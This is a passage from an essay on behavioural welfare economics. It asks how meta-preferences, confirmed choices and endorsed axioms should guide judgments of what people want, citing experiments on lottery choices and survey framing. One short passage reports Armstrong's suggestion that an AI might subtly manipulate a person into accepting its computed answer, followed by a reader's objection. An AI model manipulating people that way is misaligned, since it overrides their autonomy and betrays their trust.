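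The 2018 version handles such loops by trying every possible order of the values. It first sets every value's endorsement of itself to zero. In each order, a value can be adjusted only by those before it, and the results are then averaged across all the orders. Suppose value A has weight 3, value B has weight 2, and each is wholly against the other. If A comes first, A keeps its 3 and B falls to 0. If B comes first, B keeps its 2 and A falls to 1. The averages are 2 for A and 1 for B.

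This always gives an answer, but the answer depends on a technical choice that Ted would probably have no view about. Suppose his meta-preference has a weight of 1.5, so that m is 0.3. With ordered levels, the craving falls from 5 to 3.5, and he should abstain. With averaging, the meta-preference comes before the craving in only half the orders, so it removes 0.75 on average. The craving falls to 4.25, and he should smoke.

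A commenter suggested building an endless series of levels and seeing where the weights settle, but recognised that they might not. The rule against simple values could lose its weight at one level, regain it at the next because nothing is left to oppose it, and keep alternating.

Armstrong worried more that many people, when told "this is what you really want", would reply that it isn't, because they object to someone else deciding. He considered involving the person in working out the answer. He also suggested that an AI might subtly manipulate the person towards accepting the result if it seemed safe enough. A reader objected that people who discovered this would rebel even more. Approval gained through manipulation would also prove little, like that of the parent nudged into adopting a child.

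### What if the meta-preferences are poor?

Another critic thought many people's meta-preferences are terrible, and was less worried about applying the method to a careful moral philosopher than to people in general. People's meta-preferences also differ, which would lead them to different first-order preferences. If there are moral truths that hold for everyone, those people can't all be right.

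Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to preferences than to meta-preferences, and that he was working on the problem of people who are ignorant but confident. He doubts that there is a single true morality. He accepts that a method for working out what one person wants will give bigoted results for a bigot, although he would remove preferences that are based on factual mistakes.

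This reply seems reasonable for a man whose ordinary sympathies are fairly decent but who endorses his own cruelty because of a silly theory about strength. However, someone has to judge his meta-preferences to decide that they deserve less weight. He would presumably disagree with that judgment on the basis of those same meta-preferences, so the standard would no longer be entirely his.

### Ranking only where choices agree

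Economists usually judge whether something is better for a person by whether the person would choose it. This test gives conflicting answers when the choice depends on the frame, meaning the wording, the timing, the default or any other feature of the situation that affects the choice but shouldn't matter to whoever is judging the result. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. When a person's choices between x and y are inconsistent, they leave the two unranked.

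A ranking of this kind can't go round in a circle. Suppose it put a above b, b above c and c above a, and the person were offered all three. They couldn't choose a because c is available, b because a is available, or c because b is available. This would leave them with nothing to choose, but they have to choose something.

Pension defaults show how gaps in a ranking can arise. Suppose an employee can pay 0, 3 or 10 percent of her salary into a pension, and she pays whichever of 0 or 3 is the default, but never 10. If those are the only two frames, both 0 and 3 rank above 10, but neither ranks above the other. An employer who moves her from 0 to 3 therefore can't tell from her choices whether the change made her better or worse off.

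The gap can still have useful limits. In a later restatement of the theory, Bernheim gives the example of a man with two football tickets. The lowest price he would accept for them varies between $50 and $60, depending on the frame. We can then say that using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him.

Gaps can also matter less than they first appear to. Bernheim describes a study of default contributions to American workplace pensions that he did with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov. Workers behaved as if changing their contribution were extremely burdensome. That burden might be genuine, or it might reflect procrastination or inattention, in which case it would almost vanish if they chose in some other frame. Whether the researchers counted the burden in full or mostly ignored it made surprisingly little difference to the value of a given default. This is because only the workers who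 leave the default bear the burden, and they tend to be the ones for whom it is low.

Another way to narrow a gap is to throw out choices that rest on a misunderstanding. One of Bernheim's examples compares an investment of $10 that grows by 6 percent a day for 15 days with a promise of $24 on the fifteenth day. Both pay about the same, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24, but someone may still be willing to pay more for one than for the other. If a test shows that this person doesn't understand compound interest, there is good reason to ignore what they would pay for the investment and go by what they would pay for the promise.

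That works because one of the descriptions misled the buyer, but the employee with two defaults may fully understand both. Bernheim thinks people often construct their overall preferences only when they have to choose or answer a question. If so, a gap may remain even after we have learned everything about her.

This rule has a more serious problem in Ted's case. If he has smoked at every opportunity, it unambiguously ranks smoking above abstaining. His wish to stop doesn't count, because he has never acted on it.

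### Choosing which choice should count

One way to take Ted's wish into account is to let him choose between his choices. Suppose he decides every morning not to smoke that evening, and then smokes. We could ask him which of the two decisions should count. Economists call his answer a meta-choice.

Bernheim and Rangel don't think it can settle the matter. If Ted's answer is to guide what happens in the evening, he has to give it beforehand, when he isn't facing the cigarette. But the dispute is about whether decisions made at a distance are better than decisions made in the moment. Some think distance protects us from temptation, and others think we appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of us. A meta-choice made at a distance can't be neutral between these views.

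They also argue that a meta-choice is just another choice made in another frame. Adding it to the record can create new conflicts but can't remove old ones, because the ranking requires every choice to agree. To remove a conflict, we would have to discard the choice that the meta-choice rejects, and we would need a reason to trust the meta-choice more. If that reason is another meta-choice, Watson's regress starts again, with choices in place of desires. The meta-choices might also form a cycle, or each level might contradict the one below.

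Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, suggests asking people afterwards instead. In his example, Norah chooses an apple over a Snickers bar for the following week, but when the day comes she takes the Snickers. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the two unranked. A common alternative uses only choices made after deliberation, so it favours the apple. When someone needs to judge what is good for Norah, Ferreira would ask her which of the two choices she would now want herself to repeat. If she wants to repeat the choice of the Snickers and not the apple, the Snickers is better for her as she sees it.

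He calls a choice confirmed if, at the time of the judgment, the person would want to make it again in the same situation. Wanting to make it again is different from predicting that they would. Ted may be quite sure he will smoke tonight and still want himself not to.

Ferreira argues that confirmed choices are a better guide than consistent or carefully considered ones to what people want satisfied, to their well-being, and to which of their choices they want others to respect. In one of his examples, Norah buys standard travel insurance after slow deliberation and later wishes she had bought the premium policy. She never made a conflicting choice, so a rule based on consistency and a rule based on careful consideration would both still treat standard insurance as better for her. In another example, she gives up pork chops for vegetable roast because she has come to care about animal suffering.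 A rule that requires every choice to agree would leave the two dishes unranked indefinitely because she used to order pork.

These examples all involve someone who has at some point chosen the thing she now favours or who can simply choose differently next time. Ferreira is more cautious about a smoker who has always smoked and now says she would like to quit. Her choices and her stated wish conflict, so he makes no judgment about which is better for her. He thinks a government should still respond to both, by leaving smoking legal and offering free medical help to people who want to stop. It could also aim its nudges only at smokers who have said they would like to quit. This may be all the help someone like Ted needs, and nobody has to decide how much his craving should count.

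Timing is a difficulty for Ferreira too. Norah loved a theatre matinee last Wednesday. This Wednesday her friend Maria asks whether she wants to go again that day, and Norah says no because she was out drinking the night before. Maria is right not to take her that day, but would be wrong to conclude that Norah won't want to go next week. Similarly, Ted might disown his smoking in a survey at ten in the morning and endorse it at ten at night.

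Ferreira accepts that answers to such questions may also depend on their wording. Where that is likely, he recommends better conditions for answering: impartial advice, an oath to tell the truth, several versions of the same question, and pointing out answers that break rules the person accepts. Those measures would probably help, but someone has to decide which conditions are good. And if Ted gives different answers to two fair versions of the question, we still won't know which answer to use.

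### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Economists often respond to inconsistent choices by working out what the person would have chosen without bias. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method treats each person as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. The economist's job is then to remove the distortion. They object that nobody has explained how this inner agent is supposed to think, and that it may not exist.

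One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a mug and each of a range of sums of money. Others received a mug and said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Losing a mug apparently feels worse than not getting one. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but we can't infer from that whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

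In a workplace study they also discuss, people chose a snack to be delivered a week later. With the delivery time held constant, more of them picked unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Again, the time of choosing seems irrelevant, and the experiment doesn't show that people really wanted the apple.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. If several companies sell identical electricity and a customer picks an expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, we can safely assume that the customer wanted to pay less. We can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything about the customer's mind. We can't rank a mug against money, or an apple against a chocolate bar, in this way.

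The mug example is a problem for meta-preferences as well. Most of the students would probably agree that the value they put on a mug shouldn't depend on whether someone had just handed it to them. That meta-preference is sensible and may be strong and stable, but they could satisfy it by settling on any single value.

Hausman disputed the criticism. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that his answer still implicitly relied on an inner rational agent. Defenders of purification can also say that they are describing the preferences a person would have if they reasoned well, and that they never meant there was a real agent inside the person.

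*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) argues that both readings have problems. If the purified preferences are already in the person's mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their better judgment, which is often false. The students who wanted $7.12 for their mugs presumably didn't think they should ask for less. If the purified preferences are only hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, if a fully informed version of you would have no desire to read because it had nothing left to learn, that wouldn't mean you have no interest in reading.

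Thoma proposes starting from the person's actual desires and asking which preferences they would reach by reasoning well. This doesn't require an inner agent, and Ted's wish to quit is naturally one of the desires he reasons from. But his reasoning may not produce a complete ranking, so Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which can leave options unranked, against Sugden's argument that it has the same fault as the others.

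Thoma (March 2026) takes the point further in *The precision fallacy*. She grants, for the sake of argument, that people ought to have exact and consistent preferences. She then imagines someone choosing between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one close to nature. The person cares about all of these things but has no settled view of how much each matters. Rationality may require them to settle on some weighting, but it doesn't follow that there is already a particular weighting they ought to choose. Until they settle on one, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them.

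If that is right, better measurement won't always help, because Ted may have no exact value of m for a careful interviewer to discover. His wish to quit may be definite enough only to put m between 0.1 and 0.3. Armstrong's formula requires a single number, so anyone using it would have to choose one for Ted. Armstrong describes his method as constructing an answer, so he doesn't claim to discover an existing preference, but the arithmetic can make the answer look more exact than Ted's wishes are.

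The two approaches could be combined by running Armstrong's calculation for every value of m that fits what Ted thinks, and accepting a verdict only if it is the same for all of them. With a craving of 8 against a concern for health of 4, every value from 0.1 to 0.3 favours smoking. With 4.2 against 4, every value favours abstaining, since even the smallest cut brings the craving down to 3.78. With 5 against 4, the result depends on the value of m, so there is no verdict. Ted can then decide for himself tonight. But a doctor who has to word a leaflet for him, or an employer who has to set a default for thousands of people, can't avoid influencing the result, and will need some other reason for choosing one wording or default over another.

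## Do people change their choices to fit principles they endorse?

Ted's wish conflicts with one habit, but people can also want all their choices to obey a general rule, such as transitivity, and then break the rule without noticing. This kind of conflict is easier to study than Ted's because an experimenter can ask people whether they endorse the rule, give them choices likely to make them break it, and then show them what they did. Most of the experiments use lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and chances.

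The dispute behind them goes back to 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais put some imaginary gambles to the statistician Leonard Savage at a meeting in Paris. Savage's answers broke the sure-thing principle, part of his own theory of rational choice. According to this principle, whatever two options have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of choices that shows how easy it is to break the principle that a part shared by both options shouldn't affect the choice between them. The first choice is between €15 for certain and a lottery with a 50 percent chance of €15, a 30 percent chance of €24 and a 20 percent chance of nothing. Both options include a 50 percent chance of €15. The second choice replaces that shared part with nothing, leaving a 50 percent chance of €15 or a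 30 percent chance of €24. Under the principle, anyone who takes the certain €15 in the first choice should take the 50 percent chance of €15 in the second. But it is tempting to take the €15 when it is certain and to try for the €24 when neither prize is.

Savage thought again, changed his answers to fit the principle and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant his gambles as an argument about how a rational person would choose, and not just as evidence of how real people do. If other people react as Savage did, their meta-preference settles the conflict, but if they side with Allais, they will give up the principle.

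In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices in which they were likely to break certain principles, discussed the results with them and let them change their answers. People seemed to find transitivity compelling and wanted to correct choices that broke it. But an experimenter can easily steer people in conversations like these. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky instead gave people a written argument against whatever they had just chosen. Few of those who had broken the sure-thing principle changed their minds, though the study had only 29 participants and no real money was at stake.

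### Picking a rule first

People may change their choices out of embarrassment when an expert tells them that those choices break a principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore asked people about the principles before they made any choices. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants considered 18 rules, shown as patterns of coloured circles with a written explanation. Each circle stood for an unknown lottery. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the experimenters use it to choose for them or to choose for themselves. Six rules were standard axioms, six were meaningless, and six were control axioms, each the opposite of a standard one. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. Participants who just wanted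 to be agreeable or avoid the effort of choosing would presumably pick the control axioms too.

In the second stage, participants made 33 lottery choices, many of which earlier researchers had found to provoke rule violations. In the third, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

One conflict involved these three lotteries:

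- Black: a 20 percent chance of $10
- Grey: a 40 percent chance of $6
- White: a 20 percent chance of $7

Suppose a participant picks black when black, grey and white are all available, but picks grey when white is not. This breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule Morgenbesser broke with his pie. White is plainly worse than black, so its presence shouldn't matter, but it may make black look better by comparison. On average, black pays $2 and grey pays $2.40, so a person could reasonably prefer either. The rule only requires them to pick the same one both times, so they can satisfy it by changing either choice.

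The experimenters paid participants for one decision, drawn at random from the original and revised ones. If it was a decision to use a rule, they applied the rule to a new set of lotteries and paid out on the result. Picking a rule could therefore cost people money if it led to choices they didn't like.

The table gives the results as percentages. The last three columns cover only conflicts, cases where someone picked a rule and then broke it. These columns don't add up to 100 because some people made other changes.

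| Rule | What it requires | Picked the rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Dominance | If A has at least as good a chance as B of beating any given amount, pick A | 90 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
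| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery shouldn't change your choice | 83 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence | Swapping a part that A and B share for another shared part shouldn't change your choice | 82 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B, pick A over B again | 85 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| All six axioms | | about 85 | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| All six opposites | | 11 | 20 | 35 | 33 |

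When people's choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, and they resolved the conflict by changing either the choices or the endorsement, they kept the axiom almost four times out of five. When the rule was the opposite of an axiom, they kept it about one time in three. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, as Savage thought his was. They assume the revised decisions are a better guide to what people want, because by then people can see both the rule and what it implies.

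That seems reasonable, but some people probably changed their choices just because they read on a screen that they had broken a rule. People changed their choices in 20 percent of conflicts even when the rule was absurd, so we shouldn't count the whole 47 percent as considered judgments.

People's meta-preference for following an axiom also had no visible effect on their choices until somebody pointed out that the two conflicted. Those who had picked an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not picked it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

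Over a third of the conflicts remained even then. Tiredness may explain some of this. People left 31 percent of conflicts unchanged at their first opportunity to revise and 40 percent at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the figure rose from 33 to 65 percent. Others may have wanted to keep a good general rule but make an exception to it, as the polite guest does with cake.

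### Which principles do people correct themselves to fit?

The results behind these averages differ widely between axioms. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts, and people changed their choices to fit it in only 29 percent of those 194.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran the original analysis and got the same figures. They then analysed each axiom separately and accounted for each person giving several answers. People still picked every axiom more often than its opposite, and picking an axiom still didn't predict obeying it. But people were clearly more willing to correct their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Under the original statistical test, this was also true of branch independence.

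For some of the other axioms, this may only mean that there was too little data. Very few people had picked the opposite of consistency, so there were only seven conflicts to compare with, and people corrected 79 percent of their violations of consistency itself. The evidence on independence is stronger. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested that axiom online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts and to fit its opposite in the same percentage.

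Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people in the United States, testing only the axiom on irrelevant alternatives. On average, people corrected 21 percent of their violations of the axiom and 7 percent of their violations of its opposite. This confirms the effect, but it was smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures on the same measure were 71 and 17 percent. Most of the online participants who broke a rule they had picked did not correct themselves.

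The participants may not have been very attached to the axiom. Although 78 percent picked it, 51 percent picked its opposite, so at least 29 percent picked both. It's hard to see how anyone could endorse both. Some of these people probably weren't paying attention or hadn't understood the rules, and others may have been happy to let the experimenters choose. If so, some of the 78 percent didn't really endorse the axiom.

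Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains the differences between axioms. The original experiment presented dominance, independence and branch independence using lotteries whose prizes were other lotteries. People may sincerely want to obey such a rule and still not see that they have broken it, even when given an explanation. This is plausible, but the experiment also used different lotteries for different axioms. In some of the transitivity questions, one option was obviously better, so any violation was likely to be a slip that the person would recognise. As the researchers say, such differences make it hard to compare the axioms.

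### When there is a reason to break the rule

Another possibility is that people understand the axiom and disagree with it. Herweg and colleagues used lotteries in which someone might have a good reason to break the rule. This is one of their tests of dominance, in which a single random draw determines the result of both lotteries:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery A pays** | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
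| **Lottery B pays** | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Adding up the columns, both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30. A gives a 42 percent chance of €9, and B gives only a 38 percent chance. The average payments are:

A: 0.2 × 30 + 0.42 × 9 = €9.78

B: 0.2 × 30 + 0.38 × 9 = €9.42

The dominance axiom therefore requires choosing A. But if the draw falls in the last column, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. Someone who chose B can miss out on at most €21, in the second column. Choosing B makes some regret more likely, since A does better in 62 percent of draws, but it doesn't seem foolish to give up 36 cents on average to avoid the risk of missing out on €30.

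In the main experiment, at the University of Bonn, 237 students considered four axioms: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. The experiment included no opposite or meaningless rules for comparison. The researchers called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules and illustrated them with ice cream. In the last stage, participants reviewed all their choices for each axiom together, including choices that had obeyed it and choices for axioms they had rejected.

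Again, people who had picked an axiom were no better at obeying it. They broke it in 41 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for people who hadn't picked it.

Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up endorsing the axiom and changes their choices to fit it. They call it intentional if the person ends up not endorsing the axiom and still violates it. There were 948 cases, one for each pairing of a person with an axiom. In 59 percent, the person did not violate the axiom, and in about 16 percent the behaviour was hard to interpret. In the remaining quarter, nearly 70 percent of the violations were intentional. This is nearly the opposite of what Nielsen and Rehbeck found.

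### Who gets counted

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a conflict between an axiom and their choices only if they had picked the axiom. Their figures therefore leave out anyone who rejected transitivity, broke it and would have been happy to keep breaking it. Herweg and colleagues included such people, then checked whether excluding them changed the results. The table shows the percentage of people who picked each axiom in the two laboratory experiments, and how many of the clear violations in Bonn were intentional.

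| Axiom | Picked it in Ohio | Picked it in Bonn | Intentional, everyone in Bonn | Intentional, only those who first picked the axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90 | 83 | 45 | 13 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 68 | 73 | 43 |
| Consistency | 85 | 54 | 75 | 45 |
| Branch independence | 82 | 40 | 91 | 63 |

Excluding people who had rejected the axiom lowers the share of violations that are intentional by about 30 percentage points in each case. For transitivity and consistency, about half of the remaining violations are mistakes and half are intentional.

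It makes sense to include everyone, since people who reject an axiom are the ones who might break it on purpose. But the definition of an intentional violation may be too generous. A student who turned down an axiom, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything counts as having broken it intentionally, because only students who changed something count as having made a mistake. Turning down an axiom also doesn't always mean rejecting it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it unaided has little reason to hand over the choice.

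Herweg and colleagues considered whether participants left their choices unchanged because they were tired. In 29 percent of the intentional cases, the person had changed their mind about the axiom during the experiment. These people chose the axiom, saw what it required and then rejected it, so they are fairly convincing examples of Allais's view. In the other 71 percent, the person had rejected the axiom from the start, and some of these people may not have cared.

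The researchers gave another 112 students the same lotteries as separate lists of prizes and chances, which hid how the results went together and so removed the visible reasons for regret. The intentional shares for transitivity, consistency and branch independence hardly changed. But nobody broke dominance with the separate lists, which made the better lottery obvious, whereas 52 percent of the main group had broken it at least once.

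### How much does endorsement depend on presentation?

A majority picked transitivity in both experiments, but 82 percent supported the branch independence axiom in Ohio and only 40 percent did in Bonn. Using the majority's meta-preferences as the standard would therefore mean accepting that axiom in Ohio and rejecting it in Bonn.

Some of this difference comes from what the pictures showed. The picture of consistency in Ohio showed the same choice twice, so people only had to agree that they would choose the same way again. In Bonn it showed two lotteries with the same prizes and chances but different colours, and people had to agree to treat them alike. Someone who cares about regret can accept the Ohio version and reject the Bonn one, because the two Bonn lotteries can pay out on different draws. The pictures of dominance and branch independence also differed between the experiments.

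Only the picture of transitivity was the same in both studies, where endorsement of that axiom was 83 and 68 percent. The absurd opposites in Ohio may have made the real axioms look more sensible by contrast. The word "rule" may also have made a difference. Herweg and colleagues avoided it partly because they worried that German students would feel obliged to follow one. But the two groups also differed in country and language, and neither team randomly assigned people to different presentations, so we don't know how much of the 15-point difference was due to the presentation.

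### Arguments on both sides

In a 2024 experiment, the economists Humphrey and Kruse tested more directly how people respond to reasons for and against a principle. Herweg and colleagues note that the experiment confirmed Slovic and Tversky's old result with modern methods. The 147 participants first made a pair of choices like Allais's for real money. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Afterward, everyone chose again.

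Sixty people broke the principle before the arguments and 61 did afterwards, but many individuals had changed sides. After Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 violators switched to obeying the principle, and after Allais's, 33 of the 87 others switched to breaking it.

If the experimenters had used only Savage's argument, and people who read nothing had stuck to their choices, 28 people (19 percent) would have ended up breaking the principle. With only Allais's argument, it would have been 93 people (63 percent). These figures are rough, since everyone read an argument and we can't tell how many would have switched anyway. Still, an adviser who wanted people to accept or reject the principle could apparently sway many of them by choosing which argument to show them.

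### Seeing both versions together

Researchers can also point out a conflict without stating a principle. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments. The same investment appeared in several forms. For example, a prize might depend on two successive 50 percent chances in one form and on a single 25 percent chance in another. The researchers then showed a student both answers on one screen and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices.

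This differs from a meta-choice between two earlier choices, because students could also keep both or reverse both. When their answers had been inconsistent, they made them consistent 46 percent of the time. The researchers also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed, and students changed those only 1.9 percent of the time. So being asked to reconsider doesn't by itself make people change their answers. But students may have taken a question about two different answers as a hint that the answers should match.

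Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole procedure. Between the start of their first session and the end of their second, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. But students violated one principle about 14 percent of the time at both the start and the end. Roughly, the principle is that having passed up a safe investment earlier shouldn't affect a later choice. The lack of improvement on this principle makes it less likely that students were just trying to please the experimenters by being consistent.

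The students also gave reasons for their revisions. In 46 percent of cases they said they had made a mistake the first time, which fits Savage's account. In another 38 percent they chose the answer "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues also count this as support for the principle, arguing that thinking had helped the students understand their preferences. But it could also mean that the students formed a new preference in response to the questions.

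If the questions helped students find preferences they already had, their final answers in the two sessions should agree more often than their initial answers did. They did, but only slightly, at 72.2 percent compared with 68.1. Most of the students faced different sums of money the second time, which could have changed their answers for good reason. Among those who faced the same sums, initial answers agreed 72.5 percent of the time and final answers 77.7 percent. Even after reconsidering twice, these students gave different final answers in the two sessions to more than a fifth of the questions.

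## Do questions reveal preferences or create them?

Few people have firm views about lotteries, so it may not be surprising that experimenters could change which ones they chose. But asking a question differently can also change what people say about press freedom, abortion or a deadly disease.

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to send news back to their own countries, and 37 percent said yes. They first asked other people whether a communist country like Russia should let American reporters in, and 73 percent of that group then said yes to communist reporters. The order also affected support for letting American reporters into a communist country, which was about 90 percent when that question came first and 66 percent when it came second. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported the experiment in 1950, and *Generalization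 of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) cites it as an example of how much question order can matter.

If hearing about American reporters first never turned anyone against communist ones, then regardless of the order, 37 percent of people would have admitted communist reporters and 27 percent would have refused. The answers of the other 36 percent depended on the order, so an interviewer couldn't ask what they thought without influencing the result.

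### Fairness and the second question

The usual explanation is that the second question makes people think of fairness. People find it awkward to keep communist reporters out just after saying that Russia should admit American ones, or to insist that Russia admit Americans just after refusing to admit communists.

The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, gives a breakdown of their data. His column headings seem to be the wrong way round, but if we read them as his text describes, the numbers of people work out at these percentages:

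| Answer | Communist reporters first (174 people) | American reporters first (170 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Admit both | 57 | 74 |
| Refuse both | 33 | 14 |
| Admit only the Americans | 9 | 9 |
| Admit only the communists | 1 | 3 |

In both orders, about nine people in ten treated the two sides alike. Some of them would have done so anyway, because they believed in a free press or wanted all foreign reporters kept at home. But the order made a large difference to whether people admitted both sides or refused both.

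If we count the wish to be fair as a meta-preference, it is widely shared, and most people acted on it. But it couldn't settle whether to admit the communists, because people could satisfy it by admitting them or by keeping them out. Similarly, the wish to value a coffee mug consistently couldn't settle what value to put on it.

Stark and colleagues tested the explanation with a similar pair of questions, about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. In 1947, 23 percent of Americans said yes for unions when that question came first, and 16 percent when it came second. For businesses, 13 percent said yes when that question came first, and 24 percent when it came second. The researchers reasoned that a norm of fairness could produce such a shift only if people accept the norm, favour one side over the other, and don't think of the norm until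 they hear the second question.

Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues put both questions to 11 samples of people in ten countries. In seven samples, one side had more support than the other when each was asked about first. In six of those seven, support for the less popular side rose when its question came second. In Denmark, for example, where businesses were more popular, support for unions rose from 33 to 38 percent. The more popular side clearly lost support only in the United States and Canada, so people mostly evened out their answers by giving more support to the side they liked less. In the other four samples, people favoured neither side and the order made no difference, as the explanation predicts.

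These shifts were mostly about 5 percentage points, far less than the 36-point shift in 1948. Education made no consistent difference, although better-educated people might be expected to think of fairness without a reminder.

Other order effects are harder to explain. Americans are less willing to allow an abortion for a married woman who wants no more children just after considering a case where the baby is likely to have a serious defect. In 1979, this order lowered support from 61 to 48 percent, and Stark and colleagues found drops in almost all of their 14 samples. One explanation is that wanting no more children seems a weak reason compared with a serious defect. Another is that people assume the second question excludes defects because the first already covered them. Both explanations require people to think a defect is the better reason. But in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the two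 reasons had about equal support when each came first, and support for the married woman still fell when her case came second, by 10 or 11 points in Denmark and Norway.

Not every answer depends on the questions that came before it. Smith compared 358 questions that appeared in different contexts in a large American survey in 1988, and judged that context had probably affected about six. He thought the true rate was higher, because the survey kept closely related questions together in a fixed order. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 people in Germany about political solidarity with their own country and with Europe, and found no effect of question order on the answers.

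### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

The order of the reporter questions gave people something new to think about. In a problem published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, only the description of the outcomes changes. An unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people, and there are two programmes to choose from. Some participants read this version:

- Programme A will save 200 people.
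- Programme B has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody.

Other participants read that 400 people will die under programme A, and that programme B has a one in three chance that nobody will die and a two in three chance that 600 will. The programmes are the same as before, but 72 percent of those who read about people saved chose the certain result, compared with only 22 percent of those who read about people dying.

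Tversky and Kahneman explained this by supposing that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each extra life makes less difference than the one before. The square root is a simple function that behaves this way. The first version makes the starting point 600 deaths, so the programmes offer gains:

A: √200 ≈ 14.1

B: ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2

A therefore looks better. The second version makes the starting point no deaths, so the programmes threaten losses:

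A: −√400 = −20

B: ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3

Now B looks better. The person values lives by the same function both times, but the wording changes the starting point.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the disease problem as part of a set of experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They found the effect again, but at about half its original size (0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13). That corresponds to a gap of up to about 29 percentage points between the two versions, compared with the 50 that Tversky and Kahneman found. The effect was about as strong online as in laboratories, and about as strong in the United States as elsewhere.

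The same project repeated the reporters experiment, with North Korea as the other country for American participants. Question order still mattered, but the gap was at most about 15 points. Only 36 percent of the samples detected it on their own, and most were too small to do so reliably.

Klein and colleagues found no effect from some supposed influences. Seeing photographs with an American flag in them didn't make Americans' political views more conservative, and a faint picture of banknotes behind the questions didn't make people more favourable to the existing social system. So not every small change in the surroundings moves people's opinions. The disease problem and the reporter questions, by contrast, give people something relevant to the decision, even if only a different starting point.

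### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

People can also contradict themselves when every description stays the same and only the kind of answer changes. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered this around 1970, using pairs of bets like these:

- Safe bet: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1
- Long shot: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50

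The two bets have almost equal average payments, at about $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet when they can have only one, but often put a higher price on the long shot when they price each bet separately. This pattern is called a preference reversal. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, published in 1971, 127 of the 173 participants showed it for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

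Someone who prefers a safe bet to a long shot should presumably ask more money for it, but experiments had found people choosing the safe bet and then putting a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were careless, perhaps because the participants had no reason to think hard. In 1979 they ran their own version with real money. When people chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher about 70 percent of the time. When people chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 13 percent of the time.

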